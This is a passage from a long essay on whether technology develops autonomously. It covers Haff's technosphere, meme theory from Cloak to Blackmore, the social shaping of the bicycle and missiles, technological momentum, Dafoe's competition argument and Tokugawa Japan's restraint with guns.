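- **Control:** a person cannot control a technological system that has a wider range of behaviour than that person has.
- **Reciprocity:** a person can interact directly only with systems of roughly human size.
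- **Performance:** most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running.
- **Provision:** the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function.

An airline passenger can argue with the clerk at the desk but not with the air transport system as a whole, which affects her only through clerks, screens and seats. Her job helps keep some part of the technosphere going, perhaps a hospital or a bank. If the airline didn't get nearly all its passengers and crew home alive, people would soon stop flying with it and working for it.

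The rule of provision is weaker than Butler's conjecture about kind machines, because people can survive and function while miserable. The word "must" also refers only to a condition for the technosphere's survival, which the technosphere may fail to meet.

The rules of inaccessibility, impotence and reciprocity follow largely from size, and would be as true of an army. The rule of impotence also covers only "most" people, so a minister or a central banker could be an exception. The rule of control is the boldest and needs qualifying. A train driver can stop a train by controlling its speed, without controlling the vibration of every bolt. Similarly, a government can limit the smoke from power stations without controlling everything else they do.

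In *The technosphere in Earth System analysis*, Donges, Lucht, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017) called Haff's position extreme because it leaves people so little agency, and said it conflicts with the humanistic outlook behind sustainable development. That conflict alone is a weak objection, since the outlook could be mistaken. Their alternative is more persuasive. Haff divides the world into layers by size, whereas they describe people, organisations and machines as a network whose members adapt to one another. In a network, a person's connections matter as well as their size, so people who can do little alone may do more through a union or a state.

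Van de Poel favours a similar view, in which technology and society shape each other. He agrees that technologies are often hard to redirect, but says the reasons are partly social, such as economic interests and the distribution of power. Gaian Systems accuses Haff of championing the technosphere's interests and argues that a "humane technosphere" is conceivable. None of this measures how much influence people have, which would require comparing many attempts to redirect technologies, including the failures.

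### Weight and control

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri, Grozovski and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the mass of what people have made reached the dry weight of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Human-made mass was about 3% of that weight in 1900, and by 2020 it was doubling roughly every 20 years. Most of it is concrete, sand, gravel, bricks and asphalt. The date depends on what one counts, and including the water in living things makes it well over a decade later.

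The estimate is good evidence of how much people have built and will have to maintain or abandon. Regular doubling also fits Ellul's claim that technical progress speeds up, but a growing and richer population that wanted houses and roads would produce the same doubling.

But weight doesn't show whether people control what they build. The total would be the same whether people had planned every road or had been unable to stop building them. In an earlier census of living things, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) found that livestock outweigh humans, yet humans control livestock.

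### Markets, languages and ends

Ellul, Winner and Haff give good reasons to think that nobody intended the technological system as a whole. But a system can arise without anyone intending it and still have no ends of its own, as markets and languages do.

If the wheat harvest fails, dealers raise their prices, households buy less bread, and importers look for grain abroad. The wheat may then last until the next harvest, as if somebody had planned it. But the importers wanted a profit and the households wanted to save money, and none of them was trying to make the country's wheat last. If the government caps the price, some dealers will sell illegally above it, so the market seems to resist. We can explain all this without supposing that the market wants anything. Nor does the market have a fixed purpose of feeding people, because the same dealers will ship grain out of a hungry district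 if buyers elsewhere can pay more.

Languages also change without a plan. Over several centuries, English speakers stopped using most of the word endings of Old English and relied more on word order, though individual speakers mostly wanted others to understand them. Several of Haff's rules apply to English too, yet nobody concludes that English has ends. Most speakers can't noticeably change the language, they can interact with one another but not with the language as a whole, and they keep it in use by speaking it.

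A system without ends can still be hard to change. Someone who dislikes English spelling has to use it anyway to get an office job. But governments can sometimes change part of such a system. Turkey adopted a Latin alphabet by law in 1928, and newspapers had to use it within months, although Turkish grammar stayed much the same.

Technology might have ends even though a language does not, but showing this would take further evidence. A thermostat has something like an end because it brings a room back to the same temperature after different disturbances, and someone built it to do so. A heart has one because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. Nobody built the technosphere to preserve itself, and natural selection among technospheres can't have shaped it to do so, because there has only ever been one.

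Firms, states and individual designs do have rivals, and those that survive may have features that keep them going at the expense of the people who work for them or use them. Evidence of such features could support the reproduction view for particular technologies, even if the system as a whole has no ends.

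## Culture as replicators with human hosts, 1975 to 2025

In 1975 the American anthropologist F. T. Cloak suggested that habits can have features that keep them going at the expense of the people who practise them. He compared such a habit to a cold virus, which spreads by making its host sneeze. Other habits spread because they help people survive and have children. But in both cases, he wrote, cultural instructions "don't work for us organisms; we work for them" (reproduced in On Memetics, *Ted Cloak*, 2012).

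### What people copy and who benefits

Cloak used *instruction* to mean a piece of know-how stored in a person's nervous system, such as how to tie a knot. Other people learn it mainly by watching what its carrier does. In *The Evolutionary Success of Altruism and Urban Social Order*, Cloak (1976) asked whether an instruction leads to more copies of itself, whether it leaves its carrier with more descendants, and whether the carrier enjoys following it. An instruction becomes common only if it leads to more copies of itself. Smoking can do that because smokers enjoy it, even though it shortens their lives. Cloak's other examples were heroin and believing advertisements.

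He thought such parasites were the exception. Parents usually bring up their own children, so a habit that leaves people with more children also has more people to learn it. He called habits that are both pleasant and good for their carriers "the most common combination by far".

A year after Cloak's article, Dawkins (1976), in *The Selfish Gene*, coined the word *meme* for whatever people copy when they imitate one another, such as a tune, a fashion in clothes or a way of building arches. One of his examples was the song of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. On one island, P. F. Jenkins had found about nine songs, which young males learned from their neighbours. Occasionally a male made a mistake in copying a song, and younger birds then copied the new version accurately.

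Dawkins thought biologists had overlooked the possibility that a custom may have developed as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself", and not because it helps people, their groups or their genes. He stressed that talk of what memes are trying to do is only shorthand. It means that the memes we see are mostly the ones with features that led people to copy them.

Dawkins's clearest example is celibacy. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that priests without families have more time to influence boys who have not yet decided what to do with their lives. If so, celibacy could pass from priest to pupil for centuries, although a gene for celibacy would nearly always die out. He gave no figures on how priests spend their time.

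In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, the American philosopher Dennett (1990) wrote that "a scholar is just a library's way of making another library." The line recalls Butler's remark in *Life and Habit* that a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg. In Dennett's version, the ideas in books are what people copy, and scholars multiply them by reading books and writing new ones.

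The slogan makes scholars sound like servants, but Dennett said that most memes, "if we are lucky", spread because people value them. He listed writing, calendars and returnable bottles among the good ones. He thought the theory was interesting only for ideas that spread even though people judge them false, ugly or harmful.

Dennett's own lecture contains an odd example, a passage in which Mozart supposedly says he does not know where his musical ideas come from. Dennett had found it in a book by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. The philosopher Peter Kivy told him after the lecture that the passage was a fake, but Dennett printed it anyway, explaining in a note that it suited his purposes. The passage was useful to Dennett and Hadamard, but it misinformed readers who wanted to know about Mozart.

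Why Evolution Is True's *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017) dismisses the theory of memes as a tautology. On this view, the theory amounts to saying that memes spread because they have properties that let them spread, and anyone can study those properties without mentioning memes. The complaint is fair when a writer infers from an idea's popularity that it must be catchy, then explains the popularity by the catchiness. It does not apply to VanArsdale's work on chain letters, because he compared letters that had a particular postscript with letters that did not. But his argument would be nearly as strong without the word "meme".

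### How a costly practice can spread

Cloak used a simple example to explain how a habit can persist even though it leaves people with fewer children. In the example, he has a bad habit he enjoys, and his neighbour, who does not have it, raises more children. Some of the neighbour's children pick up the habit from Cloak or his children, enjoy it, and pass it on.

The arithmetic is easy to work out. Suppose a rare practice cuts its users' numbers by 5% in each generation, but imitation then brings in 10% more users. From one generation to the next, the number of users changes by a factor of

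1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

After 50 generations, the practice has about nine times as many users as at the start. If children could learn it only from their parents, the number of users would fall by 5% each generation, and only about 8% of the original number would remain after 50 generations. With that 5% loss, the practice spreads only if imitation adds more than about 5.26% in each generation.

This calculation holds only while the practice is rare, because users eventually run out of people to convert. This limit does not necessarily protect the population. If non-users replace themselves and users win fewer converts as the share of non-users falls, the practice still takes over, and the whole population then shrinks by 5% a generation. Cloak offered only the weak reassurance that cultural instructions, like other parasites, cannot destroy their hosts faster than they spread.

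But a practice that reduces the number of its users' descendants need not be bad for the users. People who take the contraceptive pill have fewer children, which is usually why they take it. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, American researchers who build mathematical models of culture, used reasoning like Cloak's to explain why families have become smaller. People who put off having children have more time to study and compete for posts as teachers or managers, and others tend to imitate people in those posts. Small families may have spread this way and also be what most couples want. To find out whether a technology serves human purposes, we have to consider people's aims and welfare as well as how many children they have.

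The European witch trials are a better candidate for a practice that harmed people by any standard. *Gene and Meme* (2024), a survey by the British psychologist Susan Blackmore, describes research by Hofhuis and Boudry on the trials, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Hofhuis and Boudry looked for someone who had benefited in the German city of Trier, but found that the persecutors had not profited, the trials were slow and expensive, and the accusations tore communities apart. They concluded that beliefs about witches had come to look designed to survive, although nobody had designed them or gained much from them.

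The failure to find a beneficiary rules out some explanations but does not show which features of the beliefs made the trials multiply. One likely feature is the idea that witches met in groups, which led courts to torture suspects until they named others. Each name could lead to another trial. The judges wanted to rid the city of witches, and every confession seemed to show that there were more to find.

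### Whether wheat domesticated people

In *Sapiens* (2011), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari applied similar reasoning to farming, arguing that wheat domesticated people rather than the other way round. Ten thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass in part of the Middle East. It now grows all over the world because people cleared stones, pulled up weeds, carried water and guarded the crop. Harari thought early farmers generally worked harder than foragers and had a worse diet.

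Domestication, in the strict sense, means that the breeder controls which individuals reproduce. Wheat had no such control over people, but early farmers had it over wheat, even if they didn't realise it. Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen, but people gathered and replanted more of the seeds that stayed on the stalk, until the crop could hardly spread without human help.

Farming also affected which people left descendants. In some cattle-keeping populations, a gene that lets adults digest milk became common. But this was natural selection in conditions that people had created, with no breeder in charge.

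Cloak used "domestication" more loosely. He applied it when one party's behaviour rewards or punishes what another party does, and the second party's descendants inherit the changed behaviour. In this sense we could say that wheat domesticated people by feeding them, but we would also have to say that clover domesticated the bee.

Harari's claim about health is easier to test. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied the remains of 167 people who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's adult height from the long bones and compared it with the height predicted from that person's DNA. Someone much shorter than predicted may have been ill or underfed as a child.

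After adjusting for genetic scores for height, people of the Neolithic, when farming began, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such samples. They were also 2.21 cm shorter than people of later periods, though the evidence for that gap was weaker.

The result is suggestive but not firm. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so the farmers and foragers in the sample often had different ancestors. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap between farmers and earlier foragers fell to 2.82 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 12% of samples. Penn State's *First European farmers heights did not meet expectations* points out that farming reached different parts of Europe at different times, so the people compared could have lived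 thousands of years apart.

In larger samples, where the bones and the DNA come from comparable populations but not necessarily the same people, average height changes little between the last foragers and the first farmers. Height is also only a rough measure of health, and it doesn't measure how hard people worked or whether they liked the work. It is reasonable to think that some early farmers grew up in poor health, but not that farming stunted Europeans in general.

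Defenders of farming can reply that it raised the population. Marciniak and colleagues mention the hypothesis that farming increased individual fitness (roughly, the number of surviving descendants) while health declined. This could happen if settled mothers had children closer together and more of those children reached adulthood, even in poor health. If farmers raised 10% more children to adulthood than neighbouring foragers, and both groups began at the same size, farmers would outnumber foragers by more than a hundred to one after 50 generations, even if nobody imitated them.

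So farming may have spread from parents to children, and not like one of Cloak's parasites. If the hypothesis is right, wheat and farmers' genes both multiplied, and the average farmer may still have had a harder life than a forager. The reply about population does not settle whether farming served the farmers' purposes, because they might have preferred fewer and healthier children. It does help explain why their descendants couldn't easily return to foraging. Once a valley had more people than its wild plants and animals could feed, most families had to keep farming, whether or not their ancestors had gained from it.

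### Whether people copy ideas or rebuild them

Sperber thinks that people mostly rebuild ideas in their own minds, using what they hear or see as a clue. He doubts that most culture is passed on the way wheat inherits its form, through DNA that cells copy very accurately.

In an example Blackmore discusses, someone copies a random scribble, the next person copies that drawing, and so on. Errors accumulate until the last drawing looks little like the first. But if the first drawing is a slightly crooked five-pointed star, the later ones stay close to a normal star, because each person recognises a star and already knows how to draw one.

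Dawkins replied that the star shows copying becoming more accurate as people learn to recognise familiar shapes. But natural selection also needs differences to pass from one copy to the next. Suppose people prefer a star with an unusually long point. If the next person to copy it draws a normal star, the long point disappears despite that preference. Selection can then affect whether people draw stars or circles, but it cannot gradually produce a new kind of star.

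Blackmore cites a distinction from Boudry that limits how far Sperber's objection applies. Sometimes a message only triggers something the receiver already has, as when one person's yawn sets off another's. At other times the receiver uses existing knowledge to work out something new. For example, a listener uses their knowledge of English to understand a joke they haven't heard before, and can then pass it on with a changed ending.

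Experiments support part of Sperber's view. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review work in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things. Different groups arrived at similar categories, even though individuals thought about the things in considerably different ways. Weak tendencies that people shared were enough to produce this similarity. Researchers in Sperber's tradition call such results *cultural attractors*.

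For tools, physics can have a similar effect. An apprentice who makes a stool with uneven legs soon finds that it wobbles and shortens some of them, whatever the master's stool looked like. This resembles Simondon's explanation of why there are so few kinds of engine. If many features of tools come from people solving the same problem again, fewer of them need to be explained by copying, though the useless knob on the pipe in *Erewhon* still does.

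Richerson and Boyd think that people copy items of culture too inaccurately for them to be strict replicators, but that culture evolves all the same. Suppose the best hunters in a village use arrows 2 cm longer than average. Every young man tries to copy one of these arrows, but misjudges its length by up to 5 cm in either direction. Hardly any new arrow matches its model, but the errors mostly cancel out, and the village's arrows become about 2 cm longer on average. Inheritance across the village can therefore be more reliable than any single act of copying.

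Human choice also has a larger part in Richerson and Boyd's account. People may judge a tool by how well it works, imitate whoever is most successful, or do what most of their neighbours do. Richerson and Boyd think the ability to learn in these ways spread because it usually helped the people who had it. Finding out for oneself which mushrooms are edible takes time and is sometimes dangerous. Someone who copies the neighbours will usually do better, even after picking up a few bad habits from them.

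Blackmore objects that this still treats human genes as the ultimate beneficiaries of culture. She thinks culture began to evolve for its own benefit as soon as people could imitate well. On her account, large brains and language began as burdens imposed by imitation and only later became useful to people. She also says critics ask for more accurate copying than evolution needs, because perfect copying would leave no variation for selection to work on.

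Both sides accept that culture can help or harm its carriers, so part of the dispute is about the word "replicator". But they start from different expectations. If people choose sensibly whom to imitate, a tool that spreads has probably been useful to someone. But even sensible rules for imitation can mislead. A young man who imitates everything the best hunter does may copy his lucky charm as carefully as his arrows.

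Dawkins ended his chapter on memes by saying that people, alone on earth, can rebel against the selfish replicators. Dennett thought this overstated the case, because earlier memes, including ideas of truth and beauty, had already helped to shape the people who would rebel. Stiegler raised much the same difficulty about tools. But people can still reject a meme by using one part of their culture to judge another, as when a smoker learns to read medical statistics and quits because of them.

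### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Engineers, unlike Butler's bees, know what they are trying to build, but people might still develop good designs without understanding why they work. Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019).

Participants in one experiment had a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each, and tried to make it roll down a track as fast as possible by moving the weights. The wheel is easier to set spinning when the weights are near the centre, and it can get an extra push at the start if it is slightly off balance.

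There were 14 chains of five people, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first in a chain was shown the previous person's last two arrangements of the weights, with their speeds. Afterwards the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The wheels became considerably faster along the chains, but the fifth participants understood them no better than the first.

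In another 14 chains, participants could also write a theory for the next person, but this did not speed up improvement. Most theories mentioned only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other.

So a chain of people can improve a wheel without understanding why it is better, by making changes and keeping what works. Selection by results can produce some of the improvement that Butler's critics would credit to foresight. But every participant wanted a faster wheel and could see its speed. The researchers had set that aim, much as Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs for their computer. The wheel did not improve by becoming better at getting people to make more wheels, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people served the wheel.

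Later work suggests that reasoning matters more than the experiment indicated. Osiurak, Lasserre, Arbanti and colleagues partly repeated it in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), and found that participants' understanding did increase as the wheels improved. Reasoning may have helped to improve the wheels, but participants may also have learned more because they had inherited better wheels.

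A tower-building experiment produced similar evidence. In *Roles of Technical Reasoning, Theory of Mind, Creativity, and Fluid Cognition in Cumulative Technological Culture* (2019), De Oliveira, Reynaud and Osiurak asked chains of participants to build the tallest tower they could, and tested their mental abilities. Skill at reasoning about physical objects predicted tower height better than creativity or the ability to work out what other people were thinking.

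These results are compatible with a large role for blind improvement in older crafts, whose makers had thousands of years and no theory of mechanics. They make such a role less plausible for jet engines, because engineers calculate the behaviour of many designs and reject most of them without building them. But the designers cannot foresee everything that will affect how many airlines buy an engine, and nobody fully understands how every part works.

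### Blackmore's third replicator

Kelly called people the reproductive organs of technology, and Blackmore thinks machines are beginning to take over the work of reproducing it. Besides genes and memes, *Temes* (Blackmore, 2010) describes a third kind of replicator, "digital information stored, copied, varied and selected by machines". Blackmore called them *temes*, short for technological memes, and used the name "tremes" in an edition of her encyclopedia entry.

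Blackmore's account begins with factories. A potter who copies another potter's jug may also copy its faults, but a car factory makes thousands of cars from one design, so a dent in one car does not reappear in the next. If the cars sell, the factory makes more from the same design. Cars cannot copy anything, but computers can copy files almost perfectly. In 2010 Blackmore pointed out that programs were already combining old texts into new ones. She argued that search engines also vary and select information, because each query produces a new combination of pages.

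She acknowledged that people still did most of the varying and selecting, but she expected their role to shrink and described them as stepping stones from one replicator to the next. In a reply to readers, she suggested that people might end up doing little more than supplying energy, like mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from free-living bacteria.

Blackmore thus treats digital information as the beneficiary. She suggested that our ecological troubles may be an inevitable result of the arrival of a third replicator, since people willingly provide more and more energy to run the internet. But people would also use more electricity if they simply liked watching films at home. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases where computers kept copying something after people stopped wanting what it did.

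Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), by a former enthusiast for memes, had already criticised her claim about a third replicator as handwaving. The search engine is a weak example. A page of results usually disappears when the user closes it and has no descendants. The websites it lists do last, and their owners may copy features that raise a site's ranking, but then people are doing the copying because they want visitors.

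Sperber's objection is much weaker against digital files than against memes. A computer can copy a file without recognising it or rebuilding it from a clue, and it copies errors as faithfully as everything else. Digital files therefore resemble genes more closely than stories or recipes do, but it is still doubtful whether their variation and selection take place without people.

A computer worm comes closer to what Blackmore describes. It copies itself from one machine to another, and its features affect how many machines it reaches. The machines' owners do not want it and may not know it is there. But new versions have mostly come from programmers with purposes of their own, such as theft. The chatbot personas that users pass on to one another depend on people even for the copying. A clear case of a teme would be a program that machines copied, altered and selected over many generations,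 while the machines' owners had no use for it.

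## Whether societies choose their technologies, 1967 to 2023

Dawkins thought people could rebel against the memes they carry, and perhaps they can also refuse a machine. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued that societies have little choice about the order in which they develop machines. He thought every society that tries to improve its means of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". It passes through the age of the hand mill before that of the steam mill, and has to master electricity before nuclear power. This is a form of *technological determinism*, a family of theories in which technology is a largely independent cause of social change.

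### One avenue or several

Some of Heilbroner's evidence is weak. He cited multiple invention, but Price's model shows that multiples can be common even when many possible inventions never get made. He also cited the way inventions cluster, quoting a count of 21 basically different means of flying. The count suggests that many people wanted to fly, but also that there was more than one way to do it. He added that many scientists would be willing to predict technical capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. That doesn't show they would be right, and he acknowledged that some past forecasts had been ludicrous.

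His better argument is that a machine depends on the industry available to build it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but an economical steam engine needs a large iron cylinder and a closely fitting piston, a fit that James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to achieve in the eighteenth century. Until a metalworking industry existed, nobody could have filled a country with steam mills, however much they wanted to.

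This explains why some machines can't come early, but not why there should be only one path. A hydroelectric plant needs a turbine and a generator, and good metalworking to build them, but it doesn't need a steam engine. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas concludes from a collection of surprising differences between premodern societies that more paths were open than people naively assume. Heilbroner could reply that he was writing only about societies that wanted to develop production.

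Heilbroner also asked whether a technology determines what kind of society uses it. Marx had written that the hand mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought "industrial manager" was more accurate, because the Soviet Union had similar factories but called itself socialist. A steam mill needs workers who arrive when the engine starts and someone to coordinate them, no matter who owns it. So some of what Marx blamed on capital probably came from large-scale machinery.

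But Heilbroner left room for choice. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets and science had unleashed technical change and governments had few means of guiding it.

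Hardly anyone claims that people have no influence over technology. Buzzoni's *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?* (2020) finds that even writers such as Ellul conceded that people have some. Its best example of someone who held the extreme view is Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who thought the only free act left to people was a revolution against technology itself.

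### How the bicycle got its shape

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, attacked the idea that a machine improves along a single line. In the 1880s people took many rivals to the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, seriously, and some of them sold. It is easy in hindsight to see the penny-farthing as a step towards the modern bicycle and its rivals as amusing failures. But Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which already had a chain-driven rear wheel, failed commercially.

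Pinch and Bijker began with the groups for whom the bicycle meant something, and asked what problem each group had with it. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the penny-farthing for sport and wanted speed. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, about 3.2 metres for a 40-inch wheel and 4.5 metres for a 56-inch wheel. Makers built larger wheels for these riders.

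Older men and many women considered the bicycle dangerous because a stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. For them, makers lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back. Convention also restricted women to tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of reaching church on a Sunday. Some people hated bicycles and pushed sticks into the wheels as riders passed.

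Pinch and Bijker called the end of such a dispute *closure*. Sometimes a maker just claims the problem is solved. An advertisement for the Facile, a slightly lower version of the penny-farthing, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew its height and the rider's forward position were still dangerous.

The dispute over the air tyre ended differently. John Dunlop and his supporters offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, which was worst on small wheels, but sporting riders on large wheels didn't consider vibration a problem. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads, and passers-by laughed at its sausage shape. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, and it beat every rival on the track. The tyre now solved a problem sporting riders did have, which was how to go faster. By 1898 people took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a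 rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

The study shows that what counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. As *The Social Construction of Technology* summarises the approach, designers stop changing a machine when the groups involved accept that it works for them, not because it works in some objective sense. But the air tyre won over the racers because it was faster, and their agreement could not have made it faster. The chain also had an advantage that did not depend on agreement. With twice as many teeth on the front cog as on the rear, a 28-inch wheel travels as far per turn of the pedals as the 56-inch wheel of a penny-farthing. This gave riders both speed and safety, so it is not clear that other groups would have settled on a very different machine.

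A later dispute is better evidence of choice. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the one-hour cycling distance record on a recumbent, a low bicycle whose rider leans back with his feet in front. The following year the international cycling union excluded recumbents from its races. Racing bicycles kept their upright shape because a committee chose it. The rule may not explain why few commuters ride recumbents, since they are also harder for drivers to see.

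Victorian makers and riders pursued different aims, and the safety bicycle suited enough of them. Many of the steps toward it served someone's aim, but nobody intended the overall result, so society did not choose the bicycle the way a committee chooses a rule.

### Missiles and microchips

The first American intercontinental missiles, built around 1960, typically missed by a mile or more. By the late 1980s the best missed by about 100 metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that this steady improvement, which can look like a natural progression, happened because particular institutions wanted it and worked for it.

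Accuracy matters a great deal for destroying an enemy's missiles in their concrete silos. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving the miss distance is as effective as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Reducing the miss distance by a few hundred metres matters little for deterring an attack by threatening cities. The US Navy built its first submarine missiles mainly for this kind of deterrence and did not demand extreme accuracy. The pressure for greater accuracy came largely from Air Force officers who wanted to attack silos and from Charles Stark Draper's guidance laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

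MacKenzie compared missiles with airliners, which used related navigation equipment. Once the equipment was accurate enough to get an aircraft across an ocean, airlines wanted reliability and lower costs more than further accuracy, and accuracy improved little. The same knowledge developed in two directions because the customers wanted different things. But the Cold War limited the Air Force's freedom, since officers could always argue that the Soviet Union would build accurate missiles if the United States didn't.

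MacKenzie gave a similar account of Moore's law. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Making a new generation of chips takes machines, materials and designs from many firms, which all have to be ready at the same time. Each firm knew from the forecast what the others would be working towards, and from the 1990s the industry published detailed roadmaps based on it. An engineer who doubted the forecast still had to plan for it, because his competitors would.

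So the forecast helped to make itself true, but firms can organise themselves to meet a target only if physics allows it. Smaller transistors were cheaper to make and, for decades, also faster. Manufacturers had also expected much higher processor speeds, but speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because chips were overheating.

### People with no say

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner complained that studies like the one of the bicycle look only at groups that took part in the argument. He asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to people who have been silenced or deliberately shut out. He also thought these writers cared too much about where technologies come from and too little about what they do to people. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* also questions the idea of relevant groups, and whether the approach deals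 adequately with conflicts between them.

Winner had described such people in a 1980 essay that discussed a tomato-harvesting machine developed at the University of California. The machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The state had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Researchers, large growers and machine makers influenced the design, but the pickers did not.

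The air tyre also raised the demand for rubber, and in the 1890s agents of King Leopold of Belgium took hostages and killed people to force the Congolese to collect it. A historian could add the Congolese to the list of groups affected by the bicycle, but that would not have given them any influence over it. Winner's objection does not weaken the case against a single avenue, but it does mean that showing some people chose a technology is not enough to show that society chose it.

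### Systems that grow harder to change

The American historian Thomas Hughes thought both sides were right about different stages of a system's life. He argued that a large system acquires *technological momentum* as it grows. Investors pay for facilities that will last for decades, engineers build careers on one way of doing things, and customers buy equipment that works only with that system. People can therefore shape a young system fairly easily, but later they mostly have to adapt to it.

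In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared the electricity supply of Berlin, Chicago and London. Engineers in all three cities could buy much the same equipment, and by the First World War Berlin and Chicago each relied mainly on one large utility. London's local authorities had legal powers over supply in their districts and did not want to give them up. Greater London ended up with 65 utilities and ten frequencies of alternating current, so a motor bought in one district might run at the wrong speed in the next. Engineers considered this backward, but it protected local control.

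Once an electricity supply was in use, changing its frequency was expensive. In 1926 Britain's Parliament created a board to build a national grid, which needed a single frequency of 50 cycles a second. The north-east of England used 40, so it had to convert its power stations and its customers' motors. Japan has never adopted a single frequency. Tokyo bought German generators in the 1890s and Osaka bought American ones, and the east of the country still runs at 50 cycles and the west at 60.

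Momentum explains why a change costs more later, but Britain's conversion shows that a government willing to pay can still make one. The harder problem is knowing when to act. The British writer David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that while a technology is still easy to change, people don't know enough about its effects to know what to change, and that by the time they do, the change has become expensive.

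### When competition forces free choices

The American political scientist Allan Dafoe studied competition between rivals rather than momentum within a single system. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he accepted that close studies of particular machines find plenty of choice, but argued that military and economic competition leaves much less over longer periods and across many societies. A state or firm that declines a useful technology loses territory or customers to those that adopt it, and others copy the winners.

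Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, are each deciding whether to equip their armies with a new kind of artillery. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them:

| | B declines | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A declines** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two neighbouring states, A and B, each have 3 if neither adopts the guns. The guns cost a state 1. A state that adopts them alone also takes land worth 2 to itself, and its neighbour loses 3. If B declines, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by declining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by declining. A therefore does better by adopting whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both adopt and get 2 each, which is less than the 3 they would have had if neither had adopted. Each government chose freely, and neither could have done better by changing only its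 own choice.

The outcome depends on how strong the competition is. We can vary this by multiplying the land gained and the loss suffered by a number *s*, where 1 gives the table above and 0 means that the states leave each other alone. A state that adopts alone gets 2 + 2*s*, and one that declines alone gets 3 − 3*s*. If *s* is more than 1/2, adopting is always better. If it is less than 1/3, declining is always better, and neither state buys the guns. In between, each state prefers to match the other, so both can decline if each can check that the other is declining.

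With *s* at 1, they also need a penalty. A penalty of more than 1 is enough to stop a state from adopting first, but only a penalty of more than 2 would stop it from adopting after its neighbour has.

Dafoe's mechanism gives the autonomy view a good explanation of how people can fail to redirect technology that nobody and nothing is directing. It also improves on Butler's treatise, which treated competition between people as a victory for machines. Its main danger is circular reasoning. Inferring that competition was strong because everyone adopted a weapon does not test the mechanism. A test needs separate evidence of competition, such as how often states in the region conquered one another.

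Useful technologies are also hard to recognise in advance. The Dupuy Institute quotes the claim that, apart from nuclear weapons, no new weapon has changed the balance of power until an army built it into a new system of tactics. If that is right, a state may be able to reject a new gun for years without losing power, until a rival works out how to use it. Competition also leaves people free to choose between designs that work equally well, such as alternating current at 50 or 60 cycles a second.

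### Guns in Japan and cloned children

Dafoe's mechanism implies that a refusal should last where the technology offers little advantage over rivals, or where someone can punish those who adopt it. The best-known example comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by the American writer Noel Perrin. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, put gunmaking under licence. Perrin wrote that the Japanese then went back to the sword, partly because warriors disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill them.

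Historians of Japan have cast doubt on much of this. David Howell, for instance, has described a countryside with a great many guns, which villagers used against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and some warriors still studied gunnery. The Japanese largely stopped improving guns but did not give them up.

The Japanese had little reason to improve their guns. The shoguns had defeated their main rivals by 1615, and for most of the next two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened Japan. The shogunate enforced its own controls on guns, which also helped to keep it in power. American warships arrived in 1853, and fifteen years later Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles. The restraint lasted over 200 years and ended soon after military competition returned, much as Dafoe would expect.

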